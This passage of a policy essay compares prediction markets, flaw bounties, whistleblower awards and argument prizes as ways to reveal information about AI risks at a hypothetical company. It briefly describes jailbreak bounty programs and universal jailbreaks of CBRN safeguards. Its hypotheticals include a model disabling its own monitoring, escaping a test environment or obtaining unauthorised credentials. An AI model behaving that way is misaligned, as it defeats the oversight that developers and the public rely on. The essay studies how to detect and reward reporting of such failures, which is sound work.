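An outside researcher could do the same with the Lab L contract. With $1,000, the researcher can buy about 11,325 contracts, which raises the price from 5% to 14%. The researcher then publishes a test of L's product that anyone can repeat, so the public gets the test as well as the price. If the test convinces other traders that 40% is right, and enough of them will buy at 40 cents, the researcher can sell everything for about $4,530, a profit of $3,530. A silent trader with the same belief would expect the same profit on average from holding the contracts to the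 end, but the researcher gets it within days, whatever the regulator later does.

This suits the researcher better than the employee. Other people can repeat a test of a public product, but they can't check an internal incident report, and publishing one would point to the person who leaked it. But the researcher has no reason to publish the reassuring half of the evidence before selling. Other traders can help with that because, as Osipov and Osipov point out, once a false report has moved a price, anyone who can refute it stands to profit by trading the other way and publishing the refutation. For the Lab L contract, the people best placed to refute a report often work at L.

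### Settling on a later price

Michael Abramowicz, a law professor, proposed a "deliberative market" in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets*. In *Deliberating with Prediction Markets*, he contrasts election-market traders, who don't usually explain their trades, with committee members, who try to persuade one another. His design gives traders a reason to persuade each other too, because it settles their trades on a later market price rather than on the event's outcome.

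Suppose an employee buys Lab L contracts at 5 cents each, and each contract pays its market price a month later. If the employee says nothing, other traders may push the price back to 5 cents, and the purchase earns nothing. If the employee shows them convincing evidence and the price rises to 40 cents, each contract earns 35 cents, and the employee doesn't have to wait for the regulator.

However, this design pays traders for being convincing. A forged report that fools people for a month earns as much as a genuine one, and a genuine report that takes two months to check may earn nothing. Hanson complained in *Deliberation in Prediction Markets* that Abramowicz had not tested his designs with mathematical models, simulations, laboratory experiments or field trials. Abramowicz replied in *Deliberative Prediction Markets* that he had published a simple mathematical model of this one. He agreed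 that field experiments would be even more useful, and claimed only that the design adds at least some incentive to reveal information. That claim is plausible, but nobody can tell from the argument alone how large the extra incentive is.

### A market with a chat and a random payout

Osipov and Osipov combine trading and publishing in a market meant for open scientific questions. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and can post in a public chat. The market closes only once nobody has traded for a set period. A random draw then decides the payout, with the probability of "yes" equal to the final price. If the market closes at 40%, "yes" contracts have a 40% chance of paying out, whatever the truth is. The organiser can reward people with real money in proportion to the play money they end up with.

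The organiser invites everyone to trade as if the truth decided the payout, and to post their evidence after trading. Suppose most traders know only what is public and expect one another to follow the invitation. They hold the price at the probability the public evidence supports, and no single trader has enough money to keep it anywhere else. Someone with private evidence can therefore profit only by buying at the current price, posting proof and letting the others move the price. Osipov and Osipov prove that this behaviour is self-sustaining in a simple model. They also prove that if every piece of evidence bears directly on the question, trading ends only when someone has settled the question or all the evidence is public.

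The sponsor could use such a market to ask, for example, whether L's newest model can disable its own monitoring, which is more useful to know than whether a regulator will confirm an incident. A researcher with a repeatable demonstration could profit. An employee with an internal report might not, because the proof assumes that people can verify what others post and ignore whatever they can't. Outsiders can't access L's logs, so in the model a genuine report would have no more effect than posting nothing. The authors argue informally that several of their assumptions can be relaxed, but they haven't run the market with real participants. It would also be unwise to post instructions for disabling a safety system in a public chat.

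### Buying the evidence itself

Selling evidence directly has long been difficult because a buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. The Information Bazaar, an earlier design by Weiss and colleagues, avoids this problem by having an AI agent read the information and decide for the buyer whether to purchase it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show that this still rewards half-truths. In their example, an event has a 10% chance. One piece of evidence raises the estimate to 40%, and adding a second lowers it to 20%. A seller who has both earns more by showing only the first. Under the logarithmic rule, a buyer who has read only the first piece would value it about seven times as highly as a buyer who has read both would value the pair.

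Their solution lets the AI agent return to the market before it decides and buy information about the information on offer. It can do this several times, and it still has everything it bought when it makes the final choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer should expect to do at least as well this way as under any other protocol that uses only purchased information. They have built a working server and suggest that forecasters on prediction markets could use it.

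For the Lab L contract, this would give someone a reason to pay for good news. Suppose a forecaster's agent has read the incident report and is about to buy until the price reaches 40%. L's engineers have since fixed most of the problem, and the right figure is 20%. With b at $10,000, the error would cost the forecaster $915 on average, so evidence of the fix is worth up to $915 to the forecaster. In an ordinary market, the colleague who knew about a fix could expect to make only $247.

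An agent can check whether two documents agree, but it can't easily tell whether L's staff wrote them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also describe a weakness in a related scheme they designed for training AI models. If a misleading rebuttal takes little effort to make and a lot of effort to answer, nobody puts forward the true claim. An employee would be in that position if L could dismiss their warning in a sentence but defending it would take weeks of testing.

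The evidence also goes only to the buyer. A forecaster who buys the incident report has a strong reason to keep it private and trade on it, so the public sees a price of 40% but not the report. If the sponsor wants the report, the sponsor has to buy it, and paying directly for documents raises problems that bounties and whistleblower awards also have.

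## Whether employees of AI companies may trade on what they know

In the United States, an employee who traded on L's incident report would almost certainly be breaking a promise to L and could face prosecution for fraud, although the examples so far have assumed that the employee is free to trade. Yet some people see trades like this as the point of a prediction market. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, said in 2025 that he liked how the platform "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

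Applied to AI risks, the argument for allowing insider trading is that employers and the law should let employees of AI companies trade because they have the best information about the risks, and their trades would reveal it to the public through the price.

The first premise is right about incidents inside a company but less accurate about the Lab L contract, which also depends on how the regulator works. Most employees know only about their own company, and often only about their own team.

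### What employees have bet on so far

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on Polymarket and similar sites (excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI did not reveal the person's name or trades. The data company Unusual Whales looked for suspicious bets on OpenAI events made since March 2023, considering each account's age, trading history and bet sizes. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, the pseudonymous accounts that hold traders' cryptocurrency. The positions involved the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5, and whether Sam Altman would keep his job. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

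In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, The Information reported. Nobody has publicly established that their owners worked at OpenAI.

In the largest case, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using unpublished data on the most-searched people of 2025. According to the complaint, he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to top the list, then placed new bets when internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges.

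None of these bets was about safety. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* covers the four enforcement actions that the CFTC had brought over prediction markets by then, and none of those was about AI safety either. One was the Google case, and the others concerned a US military operation in Venezuela, the wording of President Trump's speeches, and a former congressman's attendance at the State of the Union address. This may be partly because traders can win little real money on AI incidents.

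The public gained little from early hints of launches and rankings that the companies were about to announce, just as it gained little from the 2023 Manifold market on the AI statement. In Asterisk, Schwarz warns that many markets that seem to produce new information only make private information public, and he cites the OpenAI firing.

The second premise also requires the trade to move the price noticeably. That happened when a contract on the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from about 2% to 70% in the hours before the announcement. Macey and Enriques think the market worked as it should. They also describe suspected insider bets on whether Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela by the end of January 2026. These bets made about $485,000 from a stake of $38,533, apparently without moving the price much.

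The same thing could happen with the Lab L contract. Suppose the sponsor offers more money by setting b at $100,000 instead of $10,000. The employee's $1,000 trade then raises the price from 5% to only 5.9%, instead of 14%, so outsiders are less likely to notice it, but the employee's expected profit rises from $3,530 to $6,326.

### How common insider trading is

Gómez-Cram and his colleagues tried to count the likely insiders on Polymarket. They looked for suspicious timing, buying that continued regardless of price, and implausibly good records in markets where inside information was likely to exist. According to Macey and Enriques, they found 967 such accounts out of 1.72 million. These accounts traded about $28 million, or roughly $28,000 each, which was about 0.2% of the $13.76 billion of trading in the data. They made 1.3% of the profits and were active in 6% of markets.

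Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir searched much more broadly. They flagged 210,718 pairs of a wallet and a market for closer examination, using Polymarket trades between February 2024 and February 2026. Of the 197,705 pairs that had been settled, 75.03% held the winning side, compared with the 74.35% implied by the prices paid, a difference of only about 1,360 wins. But the two most suspicious groups made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the two least suspicious made $52.8 million less.

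Neither study shows whether a successful trader misused confidential information. Someone who builds a better forecasting model, or works out OpenAI's launch date from changes to its public website, can have the same trading record as an employee. Mitts and Ofir describe the trades they flagged as possible insider trading, and warn against treating the total as a measure of it.

The smaller estimate could also miss many insiders, because its method relies on a strong track record and has trouble detecting someone who trades only once, such as an employee with a single incident report. The Polymarket-wide figures are good evidence that insiders don't account for most trading, but we can learn little from them about how often AI company staff trade.

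### What US law forbids

Trading against people who know less is legal in the United States, but trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source is a form of fraud called misappropriation. The CFTC's Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011, applies this principle to the markets the agency regulates. The CFTC expressly declined to require that both sides of a trade have equal information.

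Stock markets have a second kind of insider trading, in which an executive breaches a duty to the company's shareholders. An event contract has no shareholders, as the National Law Review explains, so the relevant duty is the one owed to the source of the information. In the Google case, the CFTC alleges that the engineer owed Google duties of trust and confidentiality, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). This test applies to the Lab L contract roughly as follows.

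| Trader | What they know | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of L | An internal incident report | Breaches a duty to L |
| Friend of the employee | What the employee told them | Can share liability if they knew the employee was breaching a duty |
| Outside tester hired by L | Results covered by a confidentiality agreement | Breaches a duty to L |
| Independent researcher | Results of their own tests on L's public product | Free to trade |
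| Forecaster | Public records | Free to trade |

Defendants have several possible defenses. The CFTC's case depends on the event contract being a "swap", which generally requires the event to have a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. The Google engineer's lawyers say the identity of the most-searched person has no such consequence. They also say the United States has no authority over a foreigner in Zurich who bet on Polymarket's international exchange, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

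Courts haven't settled what counts as a swap. In November 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that one platform's sports contracts were not swaps, according to The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026). Two weeks earlier, another judge there had refused to dismiss the case against an Army sergeant accused of using classified information to bet on the Maduro operation. That judge held that misappropriation law applies to these markets but left for trial whether the contracts were swaps, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). L's employee would have a weaker argument than the Google engineer that the contract was not a swap, because a serious AI incident could plainly cost L and its customers money.

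The employee might have a stronger defense against a charge of wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for the commodities charges. An appeals court held in 2025 that confidential business information counts as property under the fraud statutes only if it has commercial value to the company. The law firm Katten points out that the complaints in the Google case describe how the search rankings and the timing of their release created value for Google. An incident report is harder to describe as commercially valuable, since L can't sell it. But L could point to the sergeant's case, in which the judge accepted that military plans get most of their value from being secret. Even if L lost that argument, the employee could still face the commodities charge, which rests on the breach of duty.

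### The argument for informed trading

Macey and Enriques argue that insider trading does much less harm in prediction markets than in stock markets. When insiders trade shares, other investors demand better prices to protect themselves, which makes it more expensive for companies to raise money. Prediction markets don't finance companies or hold people's retirement savings. They produce forecasts, which people with better information usually improve. Macey and Enriques therefore oppose any general ban on trading with non-public information.

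They still want penalties for people who breach a confidence. They also make an exception for contracts on events at particular companies, such as a merger between SpaceX and Tesla, which they say may deserve the same scrutiny as trading in the companies' shares. The Lab L contract is of this kind. Their argument therefore supports trading by the independent researcher and the forecaster, but not by the employee. To defend the employee, someone would have to show that Lab L has no good claim to keep this information secret.

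For some incidents, that is easy to believe. The law protects business secrets partly so that companies will pay to produce useful information. A mining company would have less reason to explore if it couldn't keep a discovery quiet while it bought the surrounding land. But if L hides the fact that its model escaped a test environment, secrecy mostly protects L from blame, and it is hard to see why the law should protect that secret.

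However, L could respond by producing less information or showing it to fewer people. Google said its engineer had found the search data with a tool available to all employees. If staff could profit from incident reports, L would have a strong reason to show the reports only to a few managers, which would keep engineers on other teams from learning from a near miss. L might also run fewer tests that could produce bad news. This is a guess about how companies would react, and none of the cases so far has tested it.

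Some secrets are also dangerous to reveal. In the sergeant's case, the judge cited published reports that foreign adversaries routinely study prediction market trades for clues about US operations. If Lab L has an unfixed security gap, attackers could infer from a sudden jump in the Lab L price that it is worth looking for one, though not where to look. Macey and Enriques accept that regulators should consider leaks when a disclosure would do extraordinary harm.

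Unfairness to other traders is a weaker objection. Nobody has to trade on the Lab L contract, and its sponsor has agreed to lose money to people who know more. Even the CFTC's director of enforcement, David Miller, describes the victims of insider trading as the people whose information is stolen. Insiders can still drive other traders away, but this mainly harms the platform and the sponsor, who can decide whether the information is worth losing those traders.

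The strongest objection for AI risks is that trading rewards delay. An engineer who discovers an incident on Monday can make more money by buying quietly until Friday than by telling the safety team at once, because colleagues who hear about it may trade too. The judge in the sergeant's case pointed out that publicising the operation would have destroyed the advantage that made the sergeant's trades profitable. If L's faulty model is still running, the harm from four days of silence could outweigh the benefit of the information in the price.

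### After employers forbid trading

Most of this argument makes little practical difference to staff at the companies concerned. OpenAI prohibits employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Some employers go further, such as the gun maker Smith & Wesson, which bars its staff from taking any position connected to the company, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026). Kalshi and Polymarket also changed their rules in early 2026 to stop people from trading on contracts tied to their employers.

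The platforms have been enforcing their rules more actively. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and even more in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Polymarket's international exchange lets people trade anonymously, but its head of investigations says her team has always been able to identify who might be behind an account (KJZZ, *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases*, 2026). But the same article describes a campaign worker who got around Kalshi's block on election staff.

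Rules against this trading can work even if few people are caught. If losing the job would cost L's employee $300,000, a 1.2% chance of discovery outweighs the $3,530 they expect to make on a $1,000 stake. An employee who mainly wants to warn people has better options than committing a crime for a small expected profit. Those who keep trading are likely to be the people who care most about money or think they won't get caught.

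The market can still pay independent researchers and forecasters, and they may be more willing to trade if they expect fewer insiders on the other side. The price would then be a better summary of public knowledge. But a low price would not be a sign that L's staff are unworried, because the staff most likely to know about a problem would not be trading.

### Markets inside the company

A company can avoid most of the legal trouble by running a market for its own employees. Confidential information then stays inside the company, and small prizes may be enough because nobody risks prosecution. Google, Ford and Siemens have tried this. At Siemens, traders correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline while the deadline still looked achievable in the company's planning tools.

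The best evidence comes from the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz's 2015 study of markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets were small and the rewards modest, but their forecasts beat those of the companies' own experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and results, so it gives extra weight to large mistakes.

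Google's market was too optimistic about the company. In earlier work with Justin Wolfers, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that new employees tended to bet on good news, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Biases in the markets generally shrank over time, as experienced traders bet against them. That is encouraging for forecasts of sales or launch dates, where traders soon find out whether they were right, but serious incidents may happen too rarely for anyone to learn from their mistakes.

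Employees may also worry that trading will hurt their careers. An engineer at L may not want colleagues to know she bet that a colleague's safety system would fail, especially if that colleague's manager decides promotions. Anonymous accounts help, but if the price jumps an hour after a five-person meeting, everyone can probably guess who was buying. Google's employees faced less of this pressure on some questions, because its 2005 market included many entertaining ones meant to attract users. Schwarz also included entertaining questions when he set up the current market.

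An internal market can cover better questions than the Lab L contract does. L could let its employees bet on whether any model will obtain unauthorised credentials during the next three months of testing, and settle the bets from its own logs without waiting for a regulator. This would help managers who want to hear bad news that their staff are reluctant to tell them, but it wouldn't help the public if the managers already know the bad news and want to keep it quiet.

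Managers may not want to know what their staff predict, either, because if staff put the chance of a serious incident at 40% and L released the model anyway, the market price could become evidence in a later lawsuit. A regulator could require L to run the market and share the prices, but employees who knew the regulator was watching might trade to make L look safe.

### A safe harbour for safety information

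A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Since the employee's duty is to L, L could create one by letting staff trade on specified safety information. Macey and Enriques note that a company that owns information can decide by contract who may trade on it. The trading platforms would also have to make an exception to their own bans, and L would have little reason to ask for one. Legislators could impose the exception on L, much as they already protect some whistleblowers who report to the authorities.

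The rule would need to exclude people who could cause an incident and information that would help an attacker. It could also cap each employee's stake at $1,000, which would still allow a worthwhile profit.

The hardest choice is whether employees must report an incident before they trade on it. If they can trade first, they have a financial reason to delay a warning. If they must tell the regulator first, the regulator has the full report before the trade can move the market price, so the trade adds much less information. The trade could still alert the public when a regulator receives a report and does nothing. But the Lab L contract would reward that alert poorly, because an employee who holds the contract to the end loses the whole stake if the regulator never confirms the incident.

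## Bounties and whistleblower awards compared with markets

A sponsor who wants L's incident report as well as a better probability estimate could pay for the report directly. Software companies, financial regulators and philanthropists have all bought information this way, so markets can be compared with their record.

### Three ways to pay for a report

A flaw bounty is a payment, usually from a system's owner to an outside researcher, for showing that the system has a specified kind of weakness. A whistleblower award is a payment from a public authority to someone, often an employee, whose information helped it punish a breach of the law. An argument prize goes to whoever gives the judges the most persuasive or useful reasoning on a question, so a forecaster can win one without inside information.

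| Payment | Who asks the question | Who judges | When the money comes | What the sponsor receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw bounty | Usually the system's owner | The owner | After the owner accepts the report | A demonstration of the flaw |
| Whistleblower award | Legislators, by defining violations | The authority | After the authority collects a penalty | Evidence for a case |
| Argument prize | A funder | The funder or a panel | After the contest closes | A written argument |
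| Prediction market | Whoever writes the contract | The resolution source | At resolution, or earlier if the trader sells | A price |

Only the market requires informed people to risk their own money, and only the market can pay them without anyone reading a report.

### What software security has tried

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it for free or sell it, either to the program's maker or to criminals. In December 2005, two or three groups of Russian hackers were apparently selling an attack on Windows for $4,000, according to Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006). Bounties give finders a legal buyer. *Користувачі самі винні* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, reports that Google paid a record $17.1 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, an average of about $24,000 each.

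A fixed reward reveals little about how secure a program is. Stuart Schechter proposed a reward that changes over time, and Ozment's *Bug Auctions* analysed it as a kind of auction. Suppose a sponsor offers $1,000 for a way to make L's model switch off its own monitoring, and adds $1,000 every week until someone claims the money. If the offer reaches $30,000, the flaw is probably hard to find, though perhaps nobody is looking for it. Outsiders can follow the offer much as they would a market price.

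This design also gives people a reason to wait. A researcher who finds the flaw when the reward is $5,000 and could get $6,000 a week later gains on average by waiting if the chance that someone else claims it first is below one in six. That chance is rising, because different AI models increasingly find the same flaws. Anthropic gives this as one reason why, starting in January 2027, it will publish serious software flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

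Brokers buy flaws to resell them. In the mid-2000s, firms such as iDefense paid researchers for reports and passed them only to subscribers. A year's subscription cost more than ten times what the researcher received for a report. Other users stayed exposed until the maker fixed the flaw. An economic analysis from 2005, *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, found that an unregulated broker almost always produces a worse outcome for society than a public body that warns everyone. A forecasting firm that bought L's incident reports for its paying clients would raise the same concern.

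### Contracts on whether a program will be broken

An exploit derivative is an event contract that pays if someone can break into a named program by a stated date. Rainer Böhme covered the idea in a lecture to hackers, announced in the Chaos Computer Club's *Vulnerability markets* (2005), and discussed it again in *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2006). A company that relies on the program could buy contracts as partial insurance, and people who trust the program could take the other side. The contract's price would be a running measure of the program's security.

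Böhme compared exploit derivatives with bounties (which he called bug challenges), bug auctions, brokers and insurance against cyberattacks. As Financial Cryptography quotes him, he found the derivatives and insurance acceptable and thought they would complement each other. The derivatives would show changes in risk sooner, while insurance would probably have high transaction costs. He described the comparison as qualitative and a starting point for discussion.

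It is unclear whether anyone ever traded exploit derivatives for real money, while bounties and cyber-insurance became established businesses. This is only weak evidence against exploit derivatives, because US law made event contracts hard to list for most of the past twenty years. Manifold's play-money question on whether an AI agent will seriously damage a major company closely resembles an exploit derivative.

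An exploit derivative on L's public model would pay as soon as anyone demonstrated a specified flaw in it. Its big advantage over the Lab L contract is that a researcher who can prove the flaw doesn't depend on a regulator. With the price at 5 cents and b at $10,000, the researcher could buy about 11,325 contracts for $1,000 and make a profit of $10,325 by demonstrating the flaw, so the contract would work like a bounty. Paying people to publish a working attack would be reckless, though, so the contract should accept a private demonstration to a trusted tester.

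### Bounties for flaws in AI models

In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Most schemes since then have paid for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past its model Claude's safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Over eight days, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with Claude, and four teams earned a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of questions. Anthropic paid less than 19 cents per exchange,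 and most participants earned nothing.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed, harmful biological information. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first full success against its biological and chemical safeguards in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), and the same amount in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the program ongoing.

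In March 2026 OpenAI also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty. It covers AI agents that outsiders can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's own information, and ways around its account controls. A hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify, and the program excludes ordinary jailbreaks. The announcement did not include reward amounts. By then OpenAI had rewarded 409 findings through its separate bounty for conventional security flaws since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

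These schemes can give outsiders access that a market can't. Anthropic has invited researchers to attack safeguards it had not yet deployed publicly, and it gives participants in its current scheme free access to a model for testing. But the company running a scheme asks only the questions it wants answered. None of these schemes offers an employee money for proof that the company hid an incident.

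The public also learns little from these schemes. Participants in Anthropic's scheme sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. OpenAI's biological scheme also requires a non-disclosure agreement. It makes sense to keep techniques for obtaining weapons information secret, but Anthropic's agreement also covers information about the models and safeguards being tested. If L ran such a scheme, outsiders might never find out how many times researchers had broken its safeguards.

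*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a broader system with standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared way to send each report to every company it affects. Sharing reports would matter for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because the company that pays for the report has little reason to warn the others.

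### The work of judging reports

AI has made it much harder to run a bounty. The database company Turso ended its bounty in May 2026 and said that a worthless report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read and answer, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*. The bounty for curl, a widely used software tool, had closed in January. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google stopped accepting one category of report in October because automated submissions had surged and the vast majority of them were invalid.

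Traders lose money on bad trades, but people who send bad reports to a bounty program lose almost nothing. If a bounty pays $5,000, a report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of acceptance is worth $5 to its sender, which is enough to justify a minute's work. If the bounty's owner requires a $200 deposit and returns it only when it accepts the report, sending one is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above about 4%. But the owner would then profit from each rejection, so somebody else should decide who keeps the deposit.

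Judges also have to decide how much a flaw matters. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help cyberattackers. The scale takes account of how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack needs and how easily others could find it.

In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak lets a model discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Bounty judges have to adjust for what is already known, and researchers can dispute their adjustment. In a market, the price already reflects news that everyone knows, so trading on it earns nothing.

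### Awards for whistleblowers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). If the SEC expects the maximum award to be $5 million or less and nothing counts against the whistleblower, it normally pays 30%.

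Suppose the SEC collects $10 million from Lab L for misleading investors about the incident. The employee who reported it would normally get $3 million. The employee's best trade on the Lab L contract had an expected profit of $5,561, so even a one-in-500 chance of the award is worth more. But if reporting was certain to end the employee's career and cost them $300,000, they would need at least a 10% chance of the award to break even.

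In fiscal year 2026, the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers and received about 26,000 tips, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. That is about $6,100 per tip, although most of the money was for tips from earlier years because cases take so long. Awards totaled about $60 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2023.

The SEC distributes the money unevenly, which the average doesn't show. It denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Whistleblower Network News also found that nearly 90% of the $88 million the SEC had awarded by August went to three people, so an employee with one incident report can't count on a large award.

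A whistleblower program can also fail to pay for a good report, just as the Lab L contract can. In 2025 one whistleblower helped SEC staff understand complicated transactions and identified key witnesses and documents. They received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money when it made its decision.

A trader in a prediction market can profit by keeping an incident quiet for a few days, whereas the SEC cuts whistleblower awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025. It can also pay more to people who used their company's internal reporting system. Nobody has to subsidise the awards, because they come from a fund financed by penalties on wrongdoers. However, the SEC has to read the tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 it received in 2025, and whistleblower lawyers say AI is now causing a surge in tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards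 Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026).

The main limitation for AI risks is that the SEC pays only for information about breaches of securities law. L might endanger the public without deceiving an investor. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the people who signed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

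### Protection without payment

One of those signatories, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Legal protection could matter far more to someone in that position than a few thousand dollars from a bounty or a trade.

Congress is considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting security weaknesses, violations of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry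 Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some safety staff at leading AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, even if no law has been broken. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Under the directive, once workers show that they suffered harm after making a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for a reason other than the report. This addresses a weakness that Sayidali and colleagues see in the United States, where employees can rarely prove that a dismissal was retaliation.

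These measures make it safer for L's employee to go to the authorities, but none of them pays for information or protects an employee who trades.

### Prizes for arguments

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. It put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AI as capable as humans arrived by 2070. An argument that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn the full $1.5 million.

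FTX's bankruptcy that November ended the contest six weeks before its deadline. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes.

A prize like this produces reasoning that other people can read and criticise, and it doesn't require anyone to wait until 2070. It is also open to sceptics, since the Fund would have paid as much for arguments that the risk was lower than it thought as for arguments that it was higher. But it rewards persuasion, much as Abramowicz's deliberative market does. The judges also have to admit they were wrong by a large margin. An argument that justified moving from 15% to 30% would not have won the $500,000, whereas under the logarithmic rule a trader's expected profit rises smoothly with the size of the correction.

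### Selling proof of an incident

A bounty is usually a better deal than trading for an employee with proof. If the employee puts the chance of official confirmation at 40%, the best trade on the Lab L contract has a 60% chance of losing $4,595, even though the report is genuine. A sponsor that offers a bounty for evidence of serious incidents pays once it has checked the report, even if the regulator doesn't act or no harm follows, for example because L fixes the problem.

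A risk-averse employee would accept less money in exchange for certainty. Suppose the employee has savings of $50,000 and, like the traders in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, tries to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. They would prefer any guaranteed payment above about $4,200 to the trade. If the employee's 40% estimate is right, the trade costs the sponsor $5,561 on average and reveals only a number, so the sponsor could pay less and get the whole report.

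Bounties also require a smaller reserve when information is expensive to find. A market would need a reserve of $489,000 to pay for the researcher's $20,000 of tests. A bounty of $200,000 would be enough, since the tests have a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw. The sponsor would pay $20,000 on average in both cases, but with the bounty it also gets a demonstration of the flaw. At these odds, the $35,000 and $50,000 that Anthropic and OpenAI offer would justify only $3,500 and $5,000 of work.

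However, buying internal documents raises the same legal problem as insider trading. An employee who sells L's incident report to a private sponsor breaches a duty to L, and L could sue the sponsor for encouraging the breach. Private bounties are therefore suited mainly to researchers who test public products. The authorities are better placed to buy internal evidence, but few have the power to pay for evidence of an AI risk when no law has been broken.

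### What a market can pay for

Bounty hunters need something to submit, but a market can also reward a judgment that the trader can't prove. For example, a forecaster may notice that Lab L has quietly withdrawn a feature and is advertising for three incident investigators. No bounty would pay for this, because it proves nothing. But if the forecaster concludes that the chance of a confirmed incident is 10% when the price is 5%, the best trade on the Lab L contract has an expected profit of $207. A person with long experience of AI failures can profit in the same way from a hunch they can't explain.

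A market also pays for good news, though the colleague who watched L fix its problem earns only $247. For the researcher with the $20,000 tests, the trade is worth about $4,500 after a clean result, compared with about $159,000 after finding the flaw. The $4,500 is far less than the tests cost, but a bounty would pay nothing for a clean result. Under a bounty, researchers who find nothing therefore have little reason to tell the sponsor, which can't distinguish a system that survived a hundred serious attempts from one that nobody tried to break.

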